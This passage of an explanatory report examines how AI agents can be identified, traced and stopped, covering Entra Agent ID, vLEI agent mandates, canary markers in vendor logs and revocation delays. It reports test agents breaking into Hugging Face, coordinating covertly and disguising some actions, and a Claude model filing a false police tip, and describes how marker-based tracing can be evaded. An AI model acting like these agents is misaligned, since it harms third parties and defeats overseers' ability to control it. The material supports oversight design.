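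An administrator can disable a single agent's identity. Entra then stops issuing the agent access tokens, which it needs to reach other services. The administrator can also disable a "blueprint", the template behind a group of agent identities, or block every agent identity in the company at once. There are separate policies for agents that act on behalf of employees, and for preventing employees from using agents while other agents keep working.

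If each of the hotel chain's 25 agents had its own Entra identity, the chain could stop the one buying disinfectant and leave the other 24 running. That is more precise than anything the payment networks' registries offer. But an Entra identity belongs to an agent the company has set up, and that agent may hold many conversations at the same time, so disabling it would stop them all.

The block also affects only services that rely on Entra. If the disinfectant agent uses a separate access key for the marketplace, disabling its Entra identity could cut it off from the hotel's stock records without stopping it from placing orders. The chain would need to cancel the key as well.

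Blocking all agent identities at once would presumably miss some agents, because earlier versions of Microsoft's tools created agents as ordinary applications, without an agent identity. Microsoft also warns that if a company blocks agent identities, its staff may build agents as ordinary applications instead, which would make them harder to find. The block could also disable agents that the company wants to keep, including one from Microsoft that helps manage access rules.

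Microsoft recommends first running a broad block in "report-only" mode, which shows what the block would affect without enforcing it. There would be no time for this in an emergency, so a company that wants to use the block as an emergency stop should test it beforehand.

Entra's logs help with attribution inside the company. They record agents' sign-ins and mark events in which an agent took part. The marketplace cannot look at these logs, so it has to call the hotel chain and describe what it has seen.

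### Who can withdraw each identity

| | Visa and Mastercard | Web Bot Auth | ERC-8004 | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly does it name? | An approved product, through its registered key | A web address and the keys published there | A numbered token | An agent that a company has set up, or the blueprint for a group |
| Who vouches for it? | The payment network | Whoever controls the web address | Nobody; customers can leave ratings | The company that uses it |
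| Who can withdraw it? | Presumably the payment network | Whoever controls the web address | Nobody can delete the entry, but its owner can change the file | The company's administrators |
| Can an outsider ask for that? | A shop can ask, but the network decides | The protocol has no channel for such requests | There is no issuer to ask | Only by contacting the company |

None of the four schemes identifies a single running copy of an agent. Entra comes closest. Web Bot Auth could do it if an operator published a new address for every copy, but few operators are likely to do so unless required to.

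An outsider can always refuse an agent at its own site, but it needs somebody else's cooperation to have the agent's identity withdrawn everywhere. This may work reasonably well with Visa and Mastercard in serious cases, since both have a reputation to protect and an existing relationship with the shop's bank. But they would have to weigh one shop's complaint against the interests of everyone who uses the same product, so they would probably want the developer to try to fix the fault before they removed the product.

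Amazon has dealt with this problem by contract. Tome reports that, since 4 March 2026, Amazon's agreement with its sellers has required their agents to identify themselves as automated at all times and to stop using its services immediately when Amazon asks. The same rule applies to outside developers. This gives Amazon a clear right to demand a halt and a known company to call. The agreement doesn't bind an agent whose operator has never signed it, and Amazon still has to work out which seller's agent is causing a problem.

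### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

Governments have so far offered guidance on agent identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity and access standards to AI agents. Tome understands it to mean that companies should treat an agent like any other user of their systems, with a known identity and limited rights. Entra Agent ID already works roughly this way. The approach suits agents that a company runs itself but is less useful to a marketplace that deals with other companies' agents.

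Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. As GLEIF quotes it, the framework says that existing principles such as transparency and accountability still apply, but that organisations need to translate them into practice for agents. It also calls for meaningful human control at every stage of an agent's life. A hotel chain following this advice would presumably have somebody who could stop the disinfectant agent, but a marketplace would still need a way to find that person.

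Many agents are short-lived, which helps explain why the payment networks approve whole products. GLEIF expects the people responsible for agents to issue and revoke credentials often, sometimes "on the fly". A network can review Larder once, but it could not review every copy that Larder starts for a hotel manager. GLEIF proposes that companies issue credentials to their own agents and tie them to the verifiable LEI.

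## 2026: credentials that tie an agent to a registered firm

The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds digital signatures to the LEI, so a marketplace can check whether whoever presents the hotel chain's code is entitled to use it. According to GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)*, the vLEI combines the identity of an organisation, the identity of a person who acts for it, and that person's role. In September 2026 GLEIF proposed extending this system from people to AI agents.

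### From GLEIF to an officer of the company

The vLEI is a chain of signed credentials with GLEIF at the top. GLEIF approves companies as vLEI issuers. An issuer gives the hotel chain's registered company a credential that contains its LEI. The company, or the issuer on its behalf, then gives credentials to people who work for the company. GLEIF's *Expanding vLEI Ecosystem* (2025) distinguishes credentials for official roles, such as chief financial officer, from credentials for functional roles, such as leader of a single project. Issuers set their own fees, including for revoking a credential, according to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*.

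A marketplace that receives a signed message can check in turn that the officer signed it, the company vouched for the officer, an issuer vouched for the company, and GLEIF approved the issuer. Somebody who has merely copied the LEI fails the first check, because only the officer has the secret key.

Keys get lost or stolen, so the vLEI uses a system called Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) to replace them safely. KERI gives each participant a permanent identifier and a signed log of the keys that have belonged to it. When the hotel chain's treasurer starts using a key, the log also records a digest of the next key, which the treasurer keeps somewhere safer. If a thief steals the current key, the treasurer switches to the next one. The thief can't do this because the switch requires the key that matches the digest. Other computers, called witnesses, keep copies of the log, which makes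 it hard for anyone to show different versions to different people.

The credentials use a format called Authentic Chained Data Containers (ACDC). Each credential contains a digest of the one above it, so nobody can attach the treasurer's credential to a different company. The issuer can revoke a credential by adding an entry to a log, and the revocation takes effect for others once they consult the log.

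### What an agent's mandate would contain

In its working paper, GLEIF calls the new bottom link an Agent Mandate Credential. An officer with a role credential would issue one to an agent. The agent would have its own identifier and key, but its identifier would descend from the officer's, which ties the agent to a named person from the start. A mandate for an agent that pays the hotel chain's bills might contain:

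- the agent's identifier;
- a link to the treasurer's credential, and through it to the company's LEI;
- permission to pay suppliers' invoices;
- a limit of €1,000 per payment;
- a list of approved suppliers;
- an expiry date of 31 December.

The treasurer could change or revoke the mandate without going back to the vLEI issuer, which makes frequent changes practical. GLEIF also considered letting cloud companies or specialist services issue some of an agent's credentials. It prefers that the company using the agent issue them, because someone would have to check the identity and authority of any other issuer.

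The paper is less clear about sub-agents, such as a helper that the payment agent starts to read delivery notes. GLEIF suggests at one point that a mandate could set limits on delegation in advance, but elsewhere it leaves open whether an agent may delegate at all or whether each helper needs its own mandate. Having the treasurer sign for every helper would create a very clear record, but it is poorly suited to helpers that exist for a few seconds. If agents can delegate, revoking the parent agent's mandate should also stop its helpers, provided that whoever deals with a helper checks the whole chain of delegation.

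A mandate also doesn't prove which software is running. The treasurer approves the agent in a particular configuration. GLEIF lists confirming that the agent still has that configuration when it acts as an unsolved problem. If somebody swapped the agent's model and kept its key, the mandate would remain valid.

### One supplier payment, from invoice to transfer

The working paper includes a concept for a pilot with supplier payments. It is a plan, and GLEIF reports no results from it. In the hotel chain it would work roughly like this:

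1. A supplier sends an invoice for €500 of disinfectant.
2. The payment agent compares the invoice with the purchase order.
3. The agent confirms that the goods have arrived.
4. It prepares a payment instruction.
5. It sends the instruction to a payment provider, together with references to its credentials.
6. A program called a policy engine checks the mandate, the supplier, sanctions lists and spending limits.
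7. The bank or another payment system transfers the money.
8. The system stores a signed record of what happened.

The agent never needs the hotel's bank password. The mandate shows that the agent may request the payment, and the provider uses its own access to make it.

The sixth step combines facts that the treasurer fixed in the mandate, such as the €1,000 limit, with facts that change during the day, such as the amount the agent has already spent. The policy engine has to track that amount because it isn't in the mandate.

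This count would matter if the chain's purchasing agent again ordered disinfectant twice a second. Every invoice would match a real purchase order and be paid in an amount below €1,000. With a daily limit of €10,000, the policy engine would pay 20 invoices and block the 21st. But the supplier would already have delivered the goods, and the hospital might still have none. Stopping the orders themselves would require the purchasing agent to have a mandate too, and the marketplace to check it before accepting each order.

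GLEIF doesn't settle who should run the policy engine. The candidates are the buyer's bank, the payment system, an identity network such as GLEIF's, a specialist payment company, and the buyer itself. Whoever runs it can refuse one agent's payments immediately. If the hotel chain runs its own, the company with the faulty agent also decides whether to block its payments. A bank could block them without the hotel's help, although GLEIF notes that banks have been slow to build systems for agents.

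### Whom to call, and how much each withdrawal would stop

The payment provider could learn from the credentials which agent was asking, what its limits were, which officer had authorised it and for which company. The provider could then refuse the agent without calling anyone. Somebody would have to withdraw a credential to stop the agent at other services as well.

Suppose the treasurer authorised all 25 of the hotel chain's agents, and another officer authorised the 25 agents of the second brand that belongs to the same registered company.

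| Credential withdrawn | Who would withdraw it | Agents stopped | Innocent agents among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's mandate | The treasurer | 1 | 0 |
| The treasurer's role credential | The company, or its vLEI issuer on its behalf | 25 | 24 |
| The company's credential | Its vLEI issuer | 50 | 49 |

Withdrawing the mandate is the best option, but it requires reaching the treasurer. The chain of credentials gives the treasurer's name and role, which is more than the LEI record gives, but it doesn't have to include a phone number that someone answers at night. CME's operator ID is better in this respect because it changes with each shift, while a mandate identifies the person who approved the agent, perhaps months ago.

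The treasurer may also have left the company. The company should then revoke the treasurer's role credential, which would stop all 25 agents unless another officer had already issued new mandates. If the company forgot to revoke it, the agents would keep running on a former employee's authority.

A revocation takes effect only when others check for it. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the checker has saved recent copies of the logs, and several seconds if it has to fetch everything afresh. It also roughly estimates that agents might handle 28 million everyday consumer purchases a day in the United States. At that volume, checking against saved copies would keep less than one server busy, while fetching everything afresh would need thousands. Large services would therefore rely on saved copies. If a marketplace refreshed its copies every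 ten minutes, the disinfectant agent could place up to €600,000 of orders after the treasurer had revoked its mandate.

### An Internet-Draft that records each agent's owner

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)*, proposes another way to link agents to companies. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which has no official standing. It builds on Hood's Agent Transfer Protocol, which is also a draft. The proposal expires in May 2027 unless Hood replaces it.

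In this protocol, an agent's ID leads to a signed identity document that names its owner, who can be identified by an LEI. Hood describes three levels of checking. At the first, a marketplace already knows the company from its own checks. At the second, it looks up the LEI, which shows that the company exists and that the agent's issuer recorded it as the owner, though apparently not that the company agreed. At the third, it checks the vLEI chain, which shows which officer authorised the agent and within what limits.

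The third level closely resembles GLEIF's mandate, but Hood covers sub-agents more fully. Each request would carry an ordered record of who delegated the task to whom. If a sub-agent sent a bad order, the marketplace could trace it to the agent that started the work and to the officer who authorised that agent. It could then refuse every request with the same origin, including those from sub-agents it had never seen.

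Under Hood's checks, a marketplace would have to consult the current log each time, because saved copies are not enough to show that a vLEI credential is still valid. That would close the ten-minute gap, but it would require the slower check that GLEIF considers impractical for consumer purchases. If the marketplace can't reach the log, it has to treat the result as undecided and follow a rule it set beforehand.

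This strictness could also stop agents that are working properly. An agent would fail the second level if its owner had let its LEI lapse, as many companies do. The marketplace must also confirm that GLEIF still approves the company's vLEI issuer. If GLEIF withdrew that approval, the agents of every company using the issuer would fail at once, whereas an ordinary LEI stays valid after the loss of its issuer.

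### What has been tested

The vLEI is already in operation. GLEIF added six issuers in 2025, and another qualified in October 2026. The number of vLEIs in existence is harder to find. The chair's and chief executive's statements in GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* don't give it. They mention partnerships, early supply-chain projects and 110 entries in a series of programming contests, which suggests that the vLEI's main uses are not yet established.

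Agent mandates are at a much earlier stage. GLEIF says they still need an exact data format and a standard way for payment providers to check them. Hood sets out the steps a company could take towards a pilot but doesn't report one.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran Project Aperta from Hong Kong. The press release from GLEIF (2026) refers to LEIs, but some coverage gives the impression that central banks tested the vLEI in the project, including Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*.

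BIS's *Enabling cross-border interconnectivity through open finance interoperability* (2026) describes a project that connected simulated versions of the systems that let bank customers in Brazil, Hong Kong, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom share their account data or start payments. Twenty-one organisations, including six banks and GLEIF, tried out opening a business account abroad and financing a shipment of goods. The tests used invented data and had no connection to live banks.

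The LEI served as a data field and as one way to identify companies in a directory. Participants proved their identity with X.509 certificates, the kind that also secures websites. The BIS report mentions AI agents only as a possible way to maintain Aperta's own software later. The trial is decent evidence that an LEI can help a foreign bank recognise a small company, but it provides no evidence that a vLEI can help anyone stop an agent.

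GLEIF also has an interest in seeing these credentials adopted. LEI issuers pay it a fixed fee for each code, which brought in $18.6 million in 2025. Every company that wanted to issue agent mandates would need an LEI. One of GLEIF's three objectives for that year was to make the vLEI the "prominent protocol" for organisational credentials. GLEIF is a non-profit and made a small loss, so profit is probably not the motive, but it would still be unwise to rely on its paper alone to judge whether agents need vLEIs. Several contributors to the paper came from companies that sell payment privacy or agent security.

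### Does a company have to answer for every agent?

GLEIF wants every agent to be traceable to a legal entity or another "verifiable economic actor". The best reason for this is that a company can be ordered to act. It has directors, an address and money, and it is more likely than the agent to still exist a week later.

At a workshop for GLEIF's paper, Thomas Hardjono of MIT counted five parties to a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company that runs the agent, the company that offers the payment service, and the bank. By default, it isn't clear what each party owes the others. A mandate would at least show who had authorised the agent, and so whom to call first.

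Many countries also require a human to be responsible for a business transaction. A mandate can prove that an officer approved a type of payment in advance. GLEIF concedes that courts in each country will have to decide whether this advance approval is enough when nobody approved the individual payment.

The requirement fits consumers badly because a person who shops through Larder, the invented shopping assistant, has no LEI. The credential could name Larder's developer instead, but stopping the agent at that level would affect as many people as removing Larder from a card network's registry. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer may have no company behind the agent, but a bank usually knows who they are, so tying the agent to a verified person or a payment account could identify someone to hold responsible just as well as an LEI would.

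An identifiable company may also do nothing, as Sarao carried on after the CME wrote to him. A small firm may have nobody on duty at night, and a shell company may have no staff.

The objection that a company-level stop is too broad applies to the LEI, but not to the mandate if each agent has its own key.

So accountability does not always have to lead to a legal entity. A marketplace can refuse the next order if it can identify just an account, a key or a mandate, and it needs a company or a person only for repairs and refunds. GLEIF similarly argues that until agents themselves can be reliably identified, it may be enough to control what they are allowed to do and on whose authority.

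This works only where a service can require credentials. An agent that gets into a server through a security flaw doesn't have to present a mandate.

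## July 2026: tracing an agent that shows no identity

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They showed no signature, mandate or registered number. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but it took another week for anyone to work out that they belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems.

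| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents get into its production systems; it cuts off their access on the 13th | Its tests are running |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Receives an alert about its own systems and starts stopping the tests |
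| 20 July | Confirms that both companies have found the same stolen credentials | Connects the two incidents and blocks the test from running again |
| 21 July | | Discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had an excellent record of what the agents had done. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. But the log didn't reveal where the attack came from. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It apparently didn't consider that a developer might be testing its own models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised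 its models were responsible.

The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the intrusion partly by luck. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff were investigating the alert of 19 July when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had only some of the clues, and when they had discussed the intrusion three days earlier, neither knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it.

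### What each company could stop

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing whose agents they were. It closed the way in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies were in contact.

This protected only Hugging Face. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and the tests that had produced the agents could continue. OpenAI's list of key events has no entries between the morning of 13 July and midday on 19 July, but some agents were probably active in between, since entries in the storage area they used for an improvised message board run through 19 July. This evidence comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by outside researchers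 who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

By 19 July agents were certainly active again, inside OpenAI's own research systems. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different model obtained access that earlier agents had left behind. Only OpenAI could stop this activity at the source. It received the alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

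SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR has since confirmed that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but it did not examine how OpenAI detected them, so the exact times on 19 July still depend on OpenAI's own account.

Knowing the source of suspicious activity doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it either. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems, and staff traced it to the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, and OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before agents got into Hugging Face.

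### Hundreds of agents behind one attack

OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for that internal software service. As with the hotel chain's shared access key, a log entry made with that credential couldn't show which agent had used the service.

It is hard to say how much this mattered in July. OpenAI doesn't blame the shared credential for any failure to single out an agent, and it had removed the credential from new research work by 6 July. But its staff traced both the June and July alerts to a type of test, and they stopped the agents at that level too.

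Identifying one agent would have done little to stop the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which had looked to Hugging Face like the work of a single "autonomous AI agent system". Even an agent that acted as a main coordinator sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, so the others could probably have continued without it.

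Stopping a model would also have been a poor remedy. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have hurt its customers and left nearly all the attackers running.

OpenAI stopped the whole test, and by 23 July it had shut down the known work using the internal model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. These shutdowns must have stopped many agents that had done nothing wrong, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands for the test, but no customer relied on them. A broad stop is much easier to justify for test agents than for 1,000 agents buying supplies for hotels and hospitals.

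OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or type of test. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule makes sense when attribution is slow, because staff can pause the activity before they find the responsible agent.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Hugging Face at least knew that it was under attack. A website that receives one odd message may never look for the sender.

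On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Fortune described a case from July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

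The police could discard the tip without knowing where it came from, but they had little reason to suspect an AI company's test. Only Anthropic could find the agent in its own records, and it first had to notice that something had gone wrong. The company then made another broad stop by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Planting a marker in what the agent reads

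METR wanted to know which agents had used the message board, so OpenAI ran an ordinary text search of its transcripts for the board's location and found 1,196 that contained it. METR then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. It estimated that the agents in its collection, which included some from an earlier search, had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

Chocron and colleagues propose planting such a clue deliberately. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it. The agent passes the content to its model, so the vendor, the company that hosts the model, has a copy in its logs and can search for it.

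Suppose a private individual with no LEI connects a 1,001st agent to the wholesale marketplace, and it starts buying up disinfectant. The agent runs on a home computer but uses a vendor's model. The marketplace blocks the agent's account, then traces the agent like this:

1. At 9:04:10 the marketplace answers an order with the message "Order refused, reference DQ-48KX-2291".
2. Its abuse team asks each participating vendor to search for that reference between 9:03:10 and 9:05:10. The extra minute on either side allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
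3. One vendor finds the reference in a single session and looks up the customer account behind it.
4. The vendor warns the customer, slows the account down or suspends it. If the marketplace wants the customer's name, it may need a court order.

The method doesn't need the agent's cooperation, and the operator doesn't have to register anything beforehand, as it would with an agent ID.

Tracing is simplest when the agent accepts messages or is already exchanging them with somebody. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the authorised party has to guess where it will go next and plant the marker there, for instance in a file that records when someone opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing, but nobody is falsely accused.

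### Exact text and meaning

Chocron and colleagues call the markers "canaries" and describe two kinds. An exact-text marker is a distinctive sequence of characters, such as a reference number, a filename or a long random code. The vendor finds it by searching for that sequence.

Exact text can get lost even if nobody is trying to hide. A voice agent may mishear a reference number, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before its model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use markers based on meaning, carried by the subject, tone, style or structure of the content. For example, a caller might sound worried and keep returning to travel. These markers remain even if the wording changes completely, but to detect them the vendor needs a classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties.

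Many innocent callers sound worried, so a single property like that can't identify a session. The authorised party draws up a list of suitable properties, picks *k* of them at random and plants them all. The list can be public as long as the choice stays secret. The vendor reports every session in which it detects at least *m* of the *k*. Planting five properties from a list of 30 allows 142,506 possible combinations.

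Suppose 10,000 other sessions are active during the search window. The classifier recognises each planted property 90% of the time, and it also detects each property in 10% of the other sessions. If the properties occur independently, the five-marker rule works out as follows:

| Properties required (*m*) | Chance of finding the right session | Innocent sessions reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Almost 100% | 4,095 |
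| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 815 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 86 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.1 |

Requiring four looks like the best compromise, since a person could review five or six sessions in a few minutes. But real properties tend to occur together. Someone who sounds worried is probably also more likely to repeat questions, so there could be more innocent matches.

### Tests in three settings

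Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and security challenges. They generated 200,000 artificial conversations and planted markers in the human side of some of them. They also planted markers in 10,000 real web pages and compared these with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For the security challenges, an agent tried to solve 15 purpose-built hacking exercises on isolated websites.

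Exact-text search found every reference number planted in the conversations and every random code planted in the hacking exercises. On web pages, the main risk was that the software that prepares a page for the model would remove the marker. In the reported results, simple text extraction kept nearly all the visible markers. When another language model did the extraction, each of those markers still survived more than 60% of the time.

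Meaning-based markers produced far more false matches. These are the results that Chocron and colleagues highlight for five planted properties, with the last column worked out from their rates:

| Setting | Rule | Marked cases found | False matches | False matches per 10,000 unmarked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
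| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

A vendor can't suspend 1,060 accounts to stop one agent. Stricter rules reduce false matches but also miss more true ones. Requiring all five properties on web pages cut false matches to 2.0% but found only 86.3% of the marked pages. In conversations, planting nine properties and requiring six cut false matches to 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000, and found 79.0%. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for a person to review, and on these figures it shouldn't be used without that review.

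If the agent is still in contact, the authorised party could presumably plant a second secret set and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two rounds were independent, this would cut a false match rate of 1.5% to about 0.02%, or roughly two sessions in 10,000. They probably wouldn't be, because an unusual conversation that matches once is more likely than most to match again.

The detection rates may also be somewhat higher than they would be in real use. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text to find each property in. The false match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. None of the tests used a vendor's real customer logs, which are more varied than artificial conversations.

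### What a search costs

The narrow window keeps the search manageable. If traffic is steady, a vendor that keeps 30 days of logs would search only 1/21,600 of them to cover a two-minute window. The amount of searching depends on how many sessions were active during that window, not on how long the vendor keeps its records.

Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text search on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching text in the form the model processes, which vendors already store, was about twice as fast as searching characters. The vendor can also split the search among many computers.

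Searching by meaning takes more work, because a classifier has to score every active session. The classifier can be a small language model or a lightweight program that reads the main model's internal signals. Some vendors already run similar programs to detect misuse, so the extra computing is probably manageable. Vendors would also have to keep the classifier's inputs until a request arrived.

The people involved may cause a bigger delay, because the abuse team has to plant the marker, contact every vendor that might host the model and wait for someone to review the matches. By then the marketplace will have blocked the account itself, so the marker mainly helps stop the agent from moving on to other marketplaces.

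### Could a marker have saved a week in July?

An exact-text marker might well have worked at Hugging Face. The agents read data from its systems for two days and apparently had no software between them and their model that would have removed a reference code. Hugging Face could have planted one on 12 July and asked the large vendors to search for it.

OpenAI would then have had to search its own research logs as well as its customers' sessions. Chocron and colleagues assume that every model call belongs to a customer account, but that might not be true of a developer's internal tests. A vendor that searched only its customers' sessions would have honestly reported that it found nothing.

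METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained actions that agents had disguised, and many were missing small parts. A search for text an agent had read should still have worked, because the disguises obscured what the agent had done but did not keep what it had read out of the transcript.

A marker could have helped the Philadelphia police too. Many online forms end with a confirmation number, and if Claude had read one, the number would have been in Anthropic's records. The police would still have needed a reason to think an AI agent had sent the tip.

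### When the search finds nothing

The method can't trace agents whose models run on their operators' own computers, because no vendor has a log to search. Hugging Face had thought on 16 July that the attacker might be using such a model. If none of the vendors asked had found the marker, this would have been more likely, but it could also have meant that the agent hadn't read the marker or that its vendor hadn't been asked.

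Vendors must also cooperate by keeping suitable logs, running the search honestly and not warning the operator. Chocron and colleagues assume they will, but a vendor in another country might ignore the request.

Even a correct match identifies only an account. The developer of Larder, the invented shopping assistant, might use one vendor account for all 2 million users, so suspending that account would be at least as broad as blocking Larder's signing key. And if the operator opened the account with a stolen identity, the vendor could suspend it without learning who the operator is.

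A determined operator can also alter what the agent reads before it reaches the model, which easily removes markers that rely on exact wording. Chocron and colleagues therefore use markers whose meaning the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent perform worse. The more targeted of the two kinds of rewriting they tested reduced detection from 96.9% to 93.9% on web pages, from 96.4% to 71.4% in the hacking exercises, and from 96.4% to 19.2% in conversations.

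The result for conversations is a serious weakness because scams and harassment take place there. Planting nine properties and requiring four of them for detection raised the detection rate under the same rewriting to 47%. The rewriting also damages the operator's own messages. In another test with nine properties, it lost about a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer might accept that loss, but an agent that has to fill in order forms probably couldn't.

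### Searching other people's sessions

To find one agent, a vendor has to search the sessions of everyone who was using its models at that moment. Searching for a random reference number reveals almost nothing about those users. Searching by meaning is more intrusive, because a classifier has to check, for instance, whether each person sounds worried or is reading a religious or medical website.

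Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor run the search itself, so the authorised party never sees unrelated sessions. Only approved organisations could make requests. The vendor would check that each request had a legitimate reason, limit how many it accepted and keep a record for auditors. Someone would review each match before the vendor acted on it.

These safeguards matter because the method can identify people who have done nothing wrong just as well. A government could put a unique phrase on a page about a banned protest and ask vendors which accounts had read it through an AI assistant. The request would look much like one about a runaway purchasing agent, since both would contain a short text and a time. To tell them apart, the vendor would need evidence of the harm, such as the marketplace's record of the disinfectant orders.

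## Revoking one agent: delay, innocent agents caught, and return under a new name

Suppose the wholesale marketplace has identified which of the hotel chain's agents is buying the disinfectant, and refuses its orders. The agent continues at a second marketplace, still placing two orders a second at €500 each. The chain's head of purchasing revokes the agent's credential, but the second marketplace will keep accepting the credential until it learns of the revocation.

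### How long a revocation takes to arrive

The second marketplace could ask the credential's issuer about every order. This gives the most current answer, but each order has to wait for a reply, and the issuer has to answer every service that deals with its agents. Microsoft's login system, Entra, offers no such check because Microsoft considers it too resource-intensive at scale, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security firm ERNW.

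Live checks also let the issuer see where the agent does business. To avoid this, *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a web standard, gives each credential a numbered position in a public list. The issuer revokes a credential by changing the 0 at its position to a 1. The list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes once compressed. Services download the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which credential they are checking.

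But a downloaded list goes out of date, and this standard sets no default refresh time. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, 2026), a draft internet standard for a similar list, gives an example with a refresh time of 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. A revocation can take almost twice that long to reach the marketplace. If the issuer publishes a list at midnight and the marketplace downloads it at 11:59 a.m., a revocation at 12:01 a.m. would appear in the issuer's noon list, but the marketplace may keep its old copy until 11:59 p.m., almost 24 hours after the revocation. The draft also describes a stricter method that times the refresh from when the issuer made the list, which would cut the delay to about 12 hours.

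Issuers don't need a revocation list if tokens expire quickly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, after which the agent has to request a new token and the issuer can refuse. If nobody rechecks a 300-second token before it expires, an agent that takes 20 actions a second can take up to 6,000 more after the revocation. The average is 3,000 if the revocation is equally likely at any point in the token's lifetime.

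Even shorter token lifetimes would reduce the damage, but a one-minute outage at the issuer could then stop every agent that relied on it. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks". Reid and colleagues say that reissuing tokens frequently works poorly for long-running agents. Still, one request every five minutes seems a small burden for a purchasing agent.

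An issuer can also push a message to services as soon as it revokes a credential. Microsoft calls its version Continuous Access Evaluation and allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. When ERNW tested it on users' accounts, SharePoint and Teams mostly cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These times are rough, since ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times.

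The bigger problem with Microsoft's system is coverage. ERNW found support for it in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, software that logs in under its own identity is covered only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main data interface, and developers have to opt in. Other companies' services have no direct way to join, so the second marketplace couldn't receive these messages from Entra. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a more general standard, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets different companies exchange them.

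The next table shows how much the disinfectant agent would spend in each of these times if it continued at €1,000 a second. The second marketplace would presumably run out of disinfectant long before the agent spent the larger sums.

| How the marketplace would learn of the revocation | Delay | Orders placed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed message, as on Microsoft's faster services | 40 seconds | €40,000 |
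| Pushed message, as on Exchange | Up to 5 minutes | €300,000 |
| Expiry of a five-minute token | Up to 5 minutes | €300,000 |
| Pushed message, at Microsoft's stated limit | 15 minutes | €900,000 |
| Expiry of an ordinary Entra token | Up to 90 minutes | €5.4 million |
| List refreshed every 12 hours, with the stricter timing | Up to 12 hours | €43.2 million |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes limiting each credential to a fixed number of actions, a limit that doesn't depend on time. If the hotel agent's credential covered 100 orders, the agent could place at most €50,000 of orders before it needed a new one. This works well at one marketplace, but several marketplaces would need a shared count, or the agent could place 100 orders at each.

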